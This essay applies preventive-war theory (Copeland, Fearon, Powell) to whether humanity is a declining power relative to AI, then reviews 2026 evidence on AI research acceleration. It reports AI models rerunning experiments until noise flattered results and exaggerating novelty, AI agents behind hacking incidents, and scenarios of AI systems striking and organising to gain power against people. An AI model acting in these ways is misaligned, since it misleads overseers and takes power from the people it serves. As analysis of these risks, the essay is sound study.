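# Is humanity's loss of power relative to AI deep and inevitable, or can policy reverse it?

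## Why declining powers start wars

A preventive war is one that a state starts now to avoid facing a stronger rival later. Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, defines it as a strategy of using force "to forestall an adverse shift in the distribution of power between two states". Political scientists use the idea to explain why the world's leading military powers have several times chosen to go to war when nobody was attacking them. In the best-known version of the theory, a strong but declining power has most reason to fight when it expects its decline to be deep and inevitable.

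Humanity may be in a similar position with artificial intelligence. AI systems are growing more capable, and if the trend continues, people could end up weaker than AI. But people still own the chips, train the systems and decide which ones to deploy, and few declining empires had that much control over a rival. Whether humanity resembles a declining power depends on how far its power could fall and whether people can still stop the decline.

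### The preventive motive

A state fights a pre-emptive war when it thinks an attack is imminent and strikes first. It fights a preventive war because it fears being weaker in ten or twenty years, even though no attack is imminent and one may never come. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), Levy distinguishes the two and treats the preventive motive (a declining party's reason to act while it is still strong enough) as a link between a shift in power and the outbreak of war. Leaders notice the shift and fear its consequences, and that fear makes war more likely. Levy argues that the strength of the motive depends on what the state expects about the speed of its military decline, how far behind it will end up, the likelihood of a later war, and its chances of victory. Because these expectations can be wrong, a government in a secure position can persuade itself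 to start a preventive war, and a declining one can fail to notice its decline.

The likelihood of a later war is the hardest of these to judge, because the rising rival may be peaceful. Even so, a declining state has reason to worry. It can roughly tell what the rival's present government wants, but it knows very little about what a different government will want in twenty years, and by then it will have lost the means to resist. A promise of good behaviour helps little, because nothing would make the stronger state keep it. Theorists call this the commitment problem.

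Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, gives the fullest account of how this worry turns into war. *The Origins of Major War* (Copeland 2013, first published in 2000) traces it through the two world wars and the Cold War. Copeland assumes only that states are rational, want security, and remain uncertain about one another's future intentions, so his account doesn't require any of them to be greedy or malicious.

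A rising state should wait, because it can get whatever it wants, whether safety, status or territory, more easily once it has finished growing. Copeland uses this point against hegemonic stability theory, the view of A. F. K. Organski and Robert Gilpin that a challenger tends to start the war as it draws level with the leading state. A challenger that is still growing at that point would do better to keep waiting. Hostile and friendly states will both keep the peace while they are rising, so a declining state can learn little about a rising state's intentions from years of peaceful conduct.

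Some historians think this argument is too permissive. In *New Light on 1914?*, a forum on the First World War (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), the historian Stephen Schuker argued that German leaders had no intelligence that Russia would turn hostile once it had rebuilt its army, and that a vague threat at some indefinite date does not make a war "preventive". Robert Jervis, who introduced the forum, replied that the German fears do not look unreasonable to a student of international relations. Schuker's objection works better against the justice of such a war than against Copeland's explanation of it, because Copeland needs only to show that the leaders held the fear. But the objection does expose a weakness in the argument, because without evidence about a rival's distant intentions, any estimate of the chance of a future war is a guess, and a pessimist can guess high enough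 to justify fighting.

### Copeland's theory

Copeland wants to explain major wars in particular. These are wars of the highest intensity that draw in every great power in the system, and in which one or more of them may well disappear, according to *对大战起源的另一种现实主义解读* ("Another realist reading of the origins of major war"), a long Chinese review of the book by Wei Zongyou (韦宗友, 2002). The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 and the Vietnam War do not meet this definition.

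Copeland calls his account dynamic differentials theory. The "differential" is the gap in military power between great powers, and "dynamic" refers to how leaders expect that gap to change. The theory needs both because only a state that is ahead now and expects to be behind later has the means and the motive for war. A state that is behind and falling further behind may be desperate but would lose, while one that is ahead and pulling further ahead would win but gains by waiting. Copeland's first assertion is therefore that the dominant but declining military power is the one most likely to begin a major war. Wei reports an even stronger version, in which every major war among rational, security-seeking states must be preventive.

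Older realist theories each leave out one half of this explanation. Classical realists such as Hans Morgenthau held that an even balance of power keeps the peace and a dominant state breaks it, but in Copeland's view they considered the balance only at single moments. They cannot explain why two alliance blocs of about equal strength went to war in 1914. Kenneth Waltz and other neorealists looked mainly at the number of great powers, which can stay the same for decades while peace gives way to war.

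Copeland does think the number of great powers constrains a declining state. In a system of several great powers (multipolarity), an attacker may have to fight a whole coalition, so a declining state will risk major war only if it has a significant military lead over each of the others. In a system of two (bipolarity), no third power is large enough to change the outcome, so the declining state can attack when it is only equal to its rival, and sometimes when it is weaker. Sparta and Athens were roughly equal when they went to war, as were Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs, and Copeland counts all three as two-power contests.

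His third assertion is that major war becomes more probable when leaders see the decline as "both deep and inevitable". The two words have specific meanings:

- *Depth* is how far a power will fall before its position stops worsening.
- *Inevitability* is how certain it is that the power will fall if it keeps its current policies.

The condition at the end of the second definition matters because a decline can be almost certain on the present course and still be reversible on another. In ordinary speech, an "inevitable" decline can't be reversed. For example, a naval power that has stopped building ships while its neighbour launches ten a year will almost certainly lose its lead if it carries on. Its decline is therefore close to inevitable by this definition, even though a new shipbuilding programme might end the problem within a few years.

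Copeland himself sometimes uses the word in the stronger way. In his contribution to *New Light on 1914?* he describes the preventive frame of mind as thinking that one's state is declining deeply and "there is little I can do to avoid this decline". A government could hold the first belief, that its present policy leads to deep decline, without the second, that no better policy exists. It would then have good reason to change its policy and much less reason to fight. Copeland portrays the Germany of 1914 as holding both beliefs.

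### Three forms of decline

Copeland divides power into three kinds to judge how deep a decline will go. Military power is the armed force a state has now. Economic power is its total economic activity, roughly its national product. Potential power is everything the state could still turn into economic output and then military power: population, raw materials, technical level, education, and undeveloped land. If a state leads in military power but trails badly in the other two, its lead is temporary.

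Three forms of decline follow from this. In the first, which Copeland calls entrenched relative stagnation, a state's economic, technological and social base deteriorates compared with its rivals', and eventually its army does too. Habsburg Spain before the Thirty Years War is a fair example. It still had the most formidable army in Europe, but plague had killed a good part of Castile's population around 1600 and the crown had defaulted on its debts in 1607.

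In the second form, a state can decline without anything going wrong at home. It has a strong military but less economic and potential power than its rival, which has begun to turn that potential into actual power. Copeland's central case is Imperial Germany facing Russia. Russia had three times Germany's population and forty times its land, and it was industrialising fast with French loans. Germany would have lost ground to Russia however efficient it became.

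The third form is the power oscillation, a short-term loss of military or geopolitical ground to a rival that has done well in an arms race or gained allies. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, Soviet missiles on the island threatened to suddenly improve Moscow's nuclear position, though the American economy was still far larger.

Wei reports that Copeland considers the first two forms of decline deep and irreversible, and that states suffering from them generally turn to preventive war, whether the system has two great powers or several. A state in an oscillation, which is neither deep nor irreversible, tends to take a hard line or deliberately provoke a crisis but stop short of major war, as Washington did over Cuba. The diagnosis therefore matters as much as the decline itself. Two governments losing ground at the same rate could draw opposite conclusions if one attributes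 the loss to its rival's temporary good luck and the other to its rival's size.

### The historical record

Copeland tests the theory on thirteen cases from ten historical periods, from ancient Greece to the 1960s. The seven wars from before 1900 are the three two-power contests already mentioned, the Thirty Years War, the wars of Louis XIV, the Seven Years War and the Napoleonic Wars. The other six cases are the two world wars, the outbreak of the Cold War, and three crises within it, two over Berlin and one over Cuba. In each case, he finds that the state that brought on the war or crisis foresaw its own decline.

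The Seven Years War only partly fits the theory. Frederick II of Prussia started the fighting on the continent in 1756 by invading Saxony, and he certainly feared the coalition gathering against him. But in a system of several great powers, the theory requires the attacker to be much stronger than the others, and Prussia was among the weakest. Frederick also expected an attack the following year, so his invasion was at least as much pre-emptive as preventive.

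The First World War is the most important case. Germany met the requirement of strength. By one estimate that Copeland cites, from Jacek Kugler and William Domke, it was almost as powerful in 1914 as Britain, Russia and France combined. It also expected to lose that position, because Russia would complete its army programme and its strategic railways in Poland around 1917. On 6 July 1914, the day after Berlin had promised to back Austria-Hungary against Serbia, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg told his secretary Kurt Riezler that "the future belongs to Russia, which grows and grows". He also expected a war to overturn the existing order whether Germany won or lost, so he was not looking for an easy victory.

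Copeland builds his case on two puzzles. The first is why Berlin pushed Austria forward in July 1914 after holding it back in the winter of 1912–13, when Russia had also mobilised on the Austrian border. Copeland argues that Germany had not finished its military build-up or its work on the Kiel Canal in the earlier crisis, but was ready by 1914. The second is why Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, weeks before its troops were due to fight there. Copeland thinks Berlin wanted to prevent a last-minute settlement between Russia and Austria. That same day, when the army chief Helmuth von Moltke heard that France might stay neutral, he burst out, "All we need now is for Russia to back off as well," which suggests that he did not want peace.

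The historian Marc Trachtenberg interprets July 1914 differently. He agrees that fear of decline lay behind Germany's hard line, but he thinks German leaders were gambling on a local victory over Serbia and would have chosen peace over a general war if those were the only options. The disagreement is about how governments ranked the possible outcomes.

| Government and reading | Preferences, from best to worst |
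|---|---|
| Germany, according to Trachtenberg | Local war in the Balkans; negotiated peace; status quo; continental war with allies; continental war without allies |
| Germany, according to Copeland | Continental war with allies; local war in the Balkans; negotiated peace; status quo; continental war without allies |
| France, according to Copeland | Status quo; negotiated peace; continental war with allies; continental war without allies |

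Trachtenberg adds that French and Russian leaders also talked of fighting sooner rather than later. Copeland replies that a preventive war is one started by a state that could have peace but rejects it because it thinks its decline is inevitable. He distinguishes this from the case of a state that thinks war itself is inevitable and is choosing only when to fight and with which allies. He argues that France and Russia thought war was inevitable because Germany thought its own decline was. The distinction is useful even if one agrees with Trachtenberg about the documents. Germany's decision to stay out of the Balkan crisis of 1912–13 also favours Copeland, since a government that was merely gambling on such crises would have had less reason to stay out.

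He explains the Second World War in the same way. He argues that Hitler and the German generals saw the Soviet Union as the chief geopolitical threat, watched it industrialise through the 1920s and 1930s, and concluded that only an early war could remove the threat while Germany still led. Again the lead was real. Kugler and Domke put Germany's strength in 1939–40 at almost twice that of France and Britain combined. The motive is harder to accept, because Hitler had set out a programme of conquest in the east in the mid-1920s, before the five-year plans had built Soviet heavy industry. A theory that treats Nazi ideology as background has to explain why his aims came before the Soviet rise.

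Wei admires the reasoning and archival work in Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* but suspects that readers may not accept fear of Russian growth as the main cause of both world wars. Reed (2001), reviewing the book for the *American Political Science Review*, was more favorable to the theory, calling Copeland's diagnosis and prescription "substantially correct", but credited him with only "some evidence" for the link between power differentials and great-power conflict. Trachtenberg praised the book's argument and use of sources in a comment for the publisher. When he later argued over July 1914, he did not dispute the importance of the shifting military balance.

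All thirteen cases are wars or dangerous crises. They are strong evidence that those who started major wars were usually afraid of decline, so this fear looks close to necessary for a major war. But they cannot be used to estimate how often a state afraid of decline starts a war, because the sample leaves out states that declined quietly. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 without a fight, and the Soviet Union of the late 1980s went from stagnation to collapse without attacking anyone, so fear of decline looks far from sufficient to cause a major war.

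### What would make humanity a declining power

For humanity to fit Copeland's description, people would have to be the stronger side today, meaning they could still win a contest with AI systems without unacceptable losses. Their lead would have to be shrinking, and they would have to be unable to tell what more powerful AI systems will do later. The decline would also have to be deep, leaving people much worse off than a modest loss of influence would, and inevitable, at least in Copeland's formal sense that it is nearly certain under present policies.

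The stronger sense of inevitability, that no other policy would help, needs separate proof, and the German parallel is weakest on this point. Germany could halt Russian industrial growth only by fighting Russia, whereas people build the AI systems whose growth worries them. Whether policy could reverse their decline depends largely on who holds the potential power. If people do, their decline could be steep and nearly certain on the present course but still reversible, like that of the naval power that had stopped building ships.

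Levy's definition covers a shift "between two states", so the theory applies only if humanity and AI each behave enough like a single party. Neither clearly does. Humanity consists of rival governments and companies, many of which expect AI to strengthen them against one another. AI consists of many systems from different developers, and it counts as a party only if some of those systems pursue their own aims and can act on them together. If they remain tools, power is moving from some people to others, and the theory applies to those people in the ordinary way. A state that sees a rival pulling ahead in AI may feel the preventive motive toward that rival. If AI systems do become actors but humans stay divided, the situation looks more like Copeland's multipolar world, where a power that attacks alone must also consider other powers, which may side with its target or profit from its losses.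 The low threshold for attack that Copeland finds in two-power systems would hold only if humanity and AI could each act, for practical purposes, as a single party.

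## How the available policies change the choice between waiting and war

Copeland first treats the trend in power as outside a state's control, then lets leaders try to change it. Wei explains that a government would rather stop its decline by taking a hard line, or even by provoking a crisis, if either would work, because both are less dangerous than deliberately starting a war. Whether a declining power fights therefore depends on what other options it has and how well they would work.

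### Copeland's decision model

Wikisum's *Copeland*, an archived set of notes by political science graduate students, lists the five policies Copeland considers. From softest to hardest, a government can accommodate or reassure its rival, do nothing, deter or contain it, provoke a crisis, or start a war. Copeland assumes the government picks whichever policy gives it the best chance of surviving over the foreseeable future.

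Six quantities decide which policy that is:

- the state's present military strength relative to its rival's;
- how deep its decline will be if it takes no strong action;
- how likely that decline is if it takes no strong action;
- how far harder policies could overcome the decline;
- how much those policies would raise the risk of an unintended major war;
- how likely the rival is to attack later if it keeps rising.

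Copeland predicts that, other things being equal, a state facing a worse decline will accept a higher risk of unintended war to stop that decline. Such a war can start when a state provokes a crisis to win concessions, fails, and then fights because it can't accept going back to where it started. It can also start when a state believes its rival is about to attack and strikes first, or when a state has staked so much of its reputation that backing down would make it look weak in every later dispute.

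James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (*International Organization*, 1995) explains why crises are so hard to control. A state cannot prove its resolve merely by announcing it, because if tough words made rivals moderate their demands, every state would use them. To be believed, a state must do something that a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising its army, and these actions create a real risk of war. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had predicted three days earlier that there would be "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

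Containment can also provoke the war it is meant to prevent. In the late 1620s the Habsburg general Albrecht von Wallenstein planned a Baltic fleet to counter Sweden, a fast-rising power. According to the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, a Harvard collection of rivalries between rising and ruling powers, Wallenstein saw the fleet as defensive, but the Swedish king Gustavus Adolphus took it as a threat and invaded Germany in 1630. Sweden's invasion also fits poorly with Copeland's claim that rising states should wait, although the Thirty Years War had already been going on for twelve years.

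Economic pressure carries a similar danger. A Responsible Statecraft review of Copeland's later books recounts his argument that Japan tried hard to make peace with the United States until 1941, when an American embargo pushed its leaders into a desperate war for survival. This hard-line policy short of war gave Japan a preventive motive, because its navy would weaken every month as its oil ran down.

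### An illustrative example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the six quantities fit together. Suppose a government expects a 90% chance of decline if it keeps its current policy, and a 50% chance that it would not survive a decline. The 50% reflects both the depth of the decline and the chance that the rival will attack later. If the government starts a war now, it has a 60% chance of surviving, which reflects its present military strength.

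The state could also adopt a hard-line policy, such as an arms build-up or a blockade. This policy carries a 5% risk of unintended war, which the state would have a 50% chance of surviving. If no war breaks out, the policy cuts the chance of decline from 90% to 20%.

| Policy | Calculation | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Start a war | Assumed | 0.60 |
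| Take a hard line | 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × (0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.5) | 0.88 |

If the government could only wait or fight, it would narrowly prefer to fight. When the hard-line policy is also available, war becomes a bad choice, even though the state is just as strong as before and just as likely to decline under the old policy.

The result depends mostly on whether the policy works. If *q* is the chance that decline continues despite the policy, the state's chance of survival under the policy is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × (1 − 0.5*q*), or 0.975 − 0.475*q*. This is lower than the 0.60 from war only when *q* is more than about 0.79. A policy that did not reduce the chance of continued decline, leaving *q* at 0.90, would be slightly worse than waiting, because the government would have risked war for no benefit.

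The danger of the policy matters less with these numbers. If the policy cuts the chance of decline to 20%, deliberate war is the better choice only if the risk of unintended war exceeds 75%. A leader can therefore rationally accept a policy that looks reckless if it is likely to work.

The example assumes a government chooses only once. In practice, a government could take a hard line first and go to war later if that failed, but by then it would be weaker and less likely to win. Taking a hard line first is safest when the government's lead will last long enough for it to find out whether the policy has worked.

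### Germany, Truman and Kennedy

In 1914 German leaders could find no policy that would bring *q* down. They had already tried building up the army. A 1913 bill added more than 100,000 men to the peacetime force and required a special tax on wealth, but Russia responded with a programme to enlarge its army, which was already bigger, by roughly 40%. Germany could not win an arms race against a much larger country. It had also failed to break up the alliance between Russia and France, and trying again would have meant another dangerous crisis. On Copeland's account, the options between waiting and war were either useless or nearly as risky as war.

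Some Germans disagreed. In 1911 the industrialist Hugo Stinnes argued that a few more years of peace would make Germany the economic master of Europe. If he was right, continuing to trade and leaving its neighbours alone was a good policy for Germany. But economic growth would not have removed the Russian army from Germany's border, and the generals cared most about that army.

Harry Truman had much better options in 1945. The United States was the strongest country in the world and the only one with atomic weapons, but the Soviet Union had a large population, enormous resources and the strongest army in Europe. Copeland argues that Truman's government feared the Soviet Union's long-term growth and began to contain it in the summer of 1945, before most historians date the start of the Cold War. Truman's government cut off wartime aid, limited the reparations Moscow could take from western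 Germany, withheld its atomic secrets, and kept military bases around the Soviet Union.

Truman could do this without thinking that Stalin was hostile. He wrote to his wife from the Potsdam conference that July, "I like Stalin." This supports Copeland's view that uncertainty about the future can produce hard-line policies even when leaders get on well. Other historians put more weight on Soviet conduct in Poland and elsewhere in eastern Europe, which had already alarmed Washington that spring.

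Some Americans called for a preventive war while the atomic monopoly lasted. But the United States had only around ten atomic bombs in 1946, too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union, and the Soviet army could have overrun western Europe in response. Containment promised to keep the industrial regions of western Europe and Japan out of Soviet control at much lower risk. It preserved the much larger economic base on which American power rested, though it did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb in 1949.

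John F. Kennedy faced a smaller and more easily reversible loss in 1962, when he learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. His advisers discussed doing nothing, diplomacy, a blockade, air strikes and an invasion. Kennedy chose the blockade. It could not remove the missiles already on the island, but it showed that he was willing to risk war over them and gave Nikita Khrushchev time to withdraw them. Khrushchev agreed after six days, in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

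The blockade was still very dangerous. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen recalled that the president had put the odds of war at between one in three and even. On 27 October American ships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Kennedy's choice fits Copeland's prediction that leaders will risk an unintended war to reverse a decline, but the blockade's success does not show that the risk was worth taking.

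Copeland applied the same reasoning to China in 2000. As Wei describes it, he advised the United States to keep engaging with Beijing, because America led in every kind of power and a harder policy might needlessly start a new cold war. He expected the choice to become difficult in ten or twenty years if China kept growing. American leaders would then base their decision less on China's goodwill than on how deep and irreversible they thought their country's decline was, and on how risky a hard line looked. The United States did turn towards containment within about that time, and in 2022 it restricted exports of advanced computer chips to China.

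### Why Britain did not fight the United States

Britain's decline relative to the United States was at least as certain as Germany's relative to Russia. By 1900 the United States had nearly twice Britain's population, a larger economy, and faster growth. Britain responded by giving way. In the 1890s it accepted American demands for arbitration over Venezuela's border. In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to share control of a Central American canal, and in 1903 it lost most of a dispute over the Alaskan border when the British judge on the tribunal sided with the Americans. It also reduced its naval presence in the western Atlantic.

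The case is evidence against any simple claim that deep and inevitable decline leads to war. Copeland's fuller model fits it better. He expects a state to take more risks when it is inferior in economic and potential power, but he also argues that when there are several great powers, an attacker needs a marked military lead, which Britain lacked. Britain had the world's largest navy but a small army, and it could not have conquered the United States or reliably defended Canada. It was also more worried about Germany, Russia and France, so a war across the Atlantic would have left it exposed at home.

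The British also thought a later American attack unlikely. They saw the United States as a distant country with a similar political system and no interest in invading their islands. The sixth quantity in Copeland's list was therefore low, and so was the expected harm from decline. Britain lost influence in the Western Hemisphere and eventually its leading position in the world, but it kept its independence. With the invented numbers above, waiting is better than war if a state that declines has less than about a 44% chance of being destroyed, even when decline is 90% likely and no other policy is available.

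The Belfer Center counts sixteen rivalries since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war, and the rivalry between Britain and the United States is one of the four exceptions. That three-in-four rate is not a reliable estimate of the danger, because the researchers looked for serious rivalries, and historians tend to notice the violent ones. The count also combines wars the declining side started and wars the rising side started. In the first half of the sixteenth century, for example, Francis I of France attacked the rising Habsburgs through his allies, as Copeland would expect.

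### Why the two sides can't simply agree

Even a war that improves one side's prospects destroys lives and wealth, so both sides should be able to find a peaceful deal that they prefer to fighting. Slantchev (2014) gives a simple proof in *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lectures. Two states, A and B, are dividing a territory worth 1, and the winner of a war would take all of it. A would win with probability *p*, and war would cause losses of *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and *c*<sub>B</sub> to B, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. These add up to 1 − (*c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>), which is less than the value of the whole territory, so some division must leave both better off than war.

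Suppose, for example, that A has a 60% chance of winning and that each side loses the equivalent of 10% of the territory by fighting. Both then prefer any deal that gives A between 50% and 70% of the territory to war. Slantchev calls this the bargaining range. Even a side that is certain to lose can often keep something, because its opponent would rather concede a little than fight. Decline therefore does not automatically leave a state with nothing.

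Fearon identifies two main reasons why rational states might still fight. The first is that each side knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does, and has an incentive to conceal or exaggerate them. A state in apparent decline may fight to show that it is stronger than others think. The second is the commitment problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone.

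A declining state is in the same position, because its rival can demand better terms after growing stronger. Copeland's argument relies on uncertainty about what the rival will want in the future. Fearon's doesn't need that uncertainty, since he assumes that both sides know each other's motives perfectly and that those motives never change. The rising state doesn't have to become more hostile, because an ordinary wish for a larger share is enough.

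States have occasionally had something close to an outside enforcer of their agreements. In the 1490s Portugal and Spain came close to war over the lands Columbus had reached. Pope Alexander VI proposed a dividing line, Portugal rejected it, and the two crowns agreed on a line further west in the Treaty of Tordesillas (1494). The Belfer Center attributes the peace partly to exhaustion after earlier wars, but mainly to the threat of excommunication, which would have damaged either monarchy's legitimacy. The treaty held even after Spain became far stronger than Portugal.

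A rising state can also limit its own future strength. When West Germany rearmed in the 1950s, it placed its forces under NATO command and promised not to manufacture nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. France had good reason to fear a stronger Germany, but the American troops in West Germany made the promise much easier to believe.

Concessions can make the commitment problem worse if they transfer power. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives the examples of Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. Whoever gained either territory would be stronger in the next dispute, so giving it up would invite further demands. Concessions are therefore safest when they do little to help the rival win a later war.

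Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may decide that one war to remove the threat would be cheaper than paying for deterrence indefinitely. Containment can therefore fail even while it holds the balance of power steady, if the state is no longer willing to pay for it.

### Whether decline must be deep and inevitable

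Copeland, Powell and Colin Krainin disagree about which kinds of decline are dangerous. Copeland claims only that the depth and inevitability of a decline make a major war more likely, so a state whose decline is neither deep nor inevitable could still have some preventive motive. Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power cause bargaining to break down. Krainin's *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (*Political Science Research and Methods*, 2017) shows that a slow shift can also lead to war if it persists long enough.

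Another invented example shows why both speed and persistence matter. Two states are dividing something worth 100, and war would destroy a tenth of it. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 63 to it. The shift in power will eventually reduce that chance to 40%. The rising state can always wait and fight later, even if it receives nothing in the meantime, but it values a payoff 2% less for each year of delay. Peace is possible only if the two sides' minimum demands total no more than 100.

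| Speed of the shift | Declining state's minimum | Rising state's minimum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 63 | 27 | 90 |
| 30 points in one year | 63 | 53 | 116 |
| 30 points over ten years | 63 | 44 | 107 |
| 30 points over thirty years | 63 | 30 | 93 |

In the one-year case, which is Powell's large, rapid shift, the total is well over 100, so no peaceful division can satisfy both sides. The ten-year case also ends in war, although power moves by only three points a year. A government that looked only one year ahead would miss the problem, because the rising state could secure only 29 by waiting that year and the total would be 92. In the thirty-year case, the shift is slow enough for a bargain to survive, because the rising state has to wait too long for its advantage.

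An uncertain shift can also prevent a deal. Suppose the ten-year shift may or may not happen, and both sides will find out within a year. The total then exceeds 100 if the shift is more than about 60% likely. A policy that lowered the probability below that level would make a deal possible again, even if decline remained possible.

The preventive motive is therefore strongest when decline is both deep and inevitable, but neither condition is strictly necessary, and more of one can partly make up for less of the other. In the earlier example, where decline led to the state's destruction half the time, war became the best choice only if decline stayed more than 79% likely despite the hard-line policy. If decline meant certain destruction, with everything else the same, that threshold would fall to about 39%. A government facing a decline that deep could rationally choose war even if it thought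 a policy short of war would probably work.

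## How far human power could fall relative to AI

The depth of humanity's decline, in Copeland's sense, depends on what AI systems could take from people or deny them against their wishes. Most measurements of AI progress instead cover how well the systems perform tasks that people give them.

### Capability and power

A model's capability is what it can do when given a task and the means to carry it out, while its power is what it can obtain or prevent when others oppose it. A model that can design a power station still needs land, money, permits and builders to build one, and the people who control those things can refuse. Its opponents may also have capable AI, in which case both sides improve and the balance of power between them hardly changes.

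AI's capability can therefore rise steeply while its power rises slowly. A small gain in capability can also increase its power greatly. For example, if AI systems relied on people only to repair the machines that make their chips, a modest advance in robotics could end that reliance. A company can also make a model more powerful without improving it, by giving it a bank account or control of a factory.

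In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power, because much weaker systems would pose little threat and much stronger ones would have no reason to bargain. The wider the gap in power, the less the stronger side loses in a conflict. Goldstein compares the position of much stronger systems to that of people stepping on anthills. He also describes how AI systems might turn ability into power. They could go on strike at the companies that employ them, pool money for shared projects, set up police forces to protect one another, and eventually tax their members. Each step requires property, coordination or legal tolerance, none of which a model gains by scoring better on a test.

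Test scores are an imperfect guide even to ordinary usefulness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two of them lead its index of AI capabilities. But AI agents already have some power over unwilling people. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions several hacking incidents in 2026 for which AI agents were responsible, and each break-in was a small exercise of power against the system's owner.

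### How fast capability is rising

The best current evidence on the trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR's researchers access to internal data for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers reviewed training compute, staffing data, employee surveys, and test results for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

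METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement behind this estimate, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, comes from Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many test scores into one number. Scores for Anthropic's models on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz adds that the unreleased models make it untenable to interpret this as a single jump with no lasting change of pace, although the public models alone could still suggest that.

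METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. In informal polls, employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees does not necessarily speed up the company by the same amount.

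Both figures could be roughly right. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other 45% as slow as before, the whole job takes 0.55 ÷ 12 + 0.45, or about half the original time, so the pace of progress doubles. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, progress would be only about 2.2 times as fast as before. Much greater acceleration would require AI to speed up the remaining 45% too.

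The doubling is also uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. The estimate could instead be too low for the coming year if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress within twelve months, but it isn't confident, because it has changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times. Outsiders can't easily check METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

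METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, although those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR did not conclude that AI was already close to overpowering people, even though its capabilities were rising faster.

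### Whether AI can do research alone

METR studied people and AI working together, whereas Epoch AI tested whether a model could carry out a whole research project without human help. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the experiment, in which researchers asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better way of training AI. They chose a recent human invention that neither model had seen, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave each model 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, then compared its results with the human method's improvement over a strong baseline.

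Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human gain. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 35% of it on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. After the researchers corrected for this and excluded improvements from repeated runs, the figure was 15%. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until random variation made their methods look better, and both exaggerated how new the methods were in their write-ups. A human researcher would have to check all such work, which would reduce the time it saves.

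The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human paper during training but still fell short of its result. This suggests that they struggled to carry out ideas as well as to think of them. Owen and Bye also stress that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the 15% figure describes AI from some months ago.

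A separate experiment had a similar outcome. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars of computing, and six days. The original researchers reviewed the two papers the agents produced and rejected both. The agents proposed some impressive directions but abandoned them after testing them on poor data, and they stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach.

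These findings are compatible with METR's. METR's data can show that a company with human researchers is moving faster, but not how much AI could do without them. In Epoch's experiment, two models failed to complete one whole project alone, but they might still have helped a skilled team, and the experiment didn't measure how much. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described METR's conclusions similarly in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that AI was speeding up the company's research but could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. So in late 2026 AI capability was growing quickly, and AI research still needed people.

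### Mohseni's model

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) presents a formal model of how much that need protects people. Many economists and heads of AI companies hope that people and AI will stay useful to each other, and that this will keep the relationship good for both. Mohseni asks under what conditions people would remain at least as well off as they were before AI, even if the AI placed no value on human welfare.

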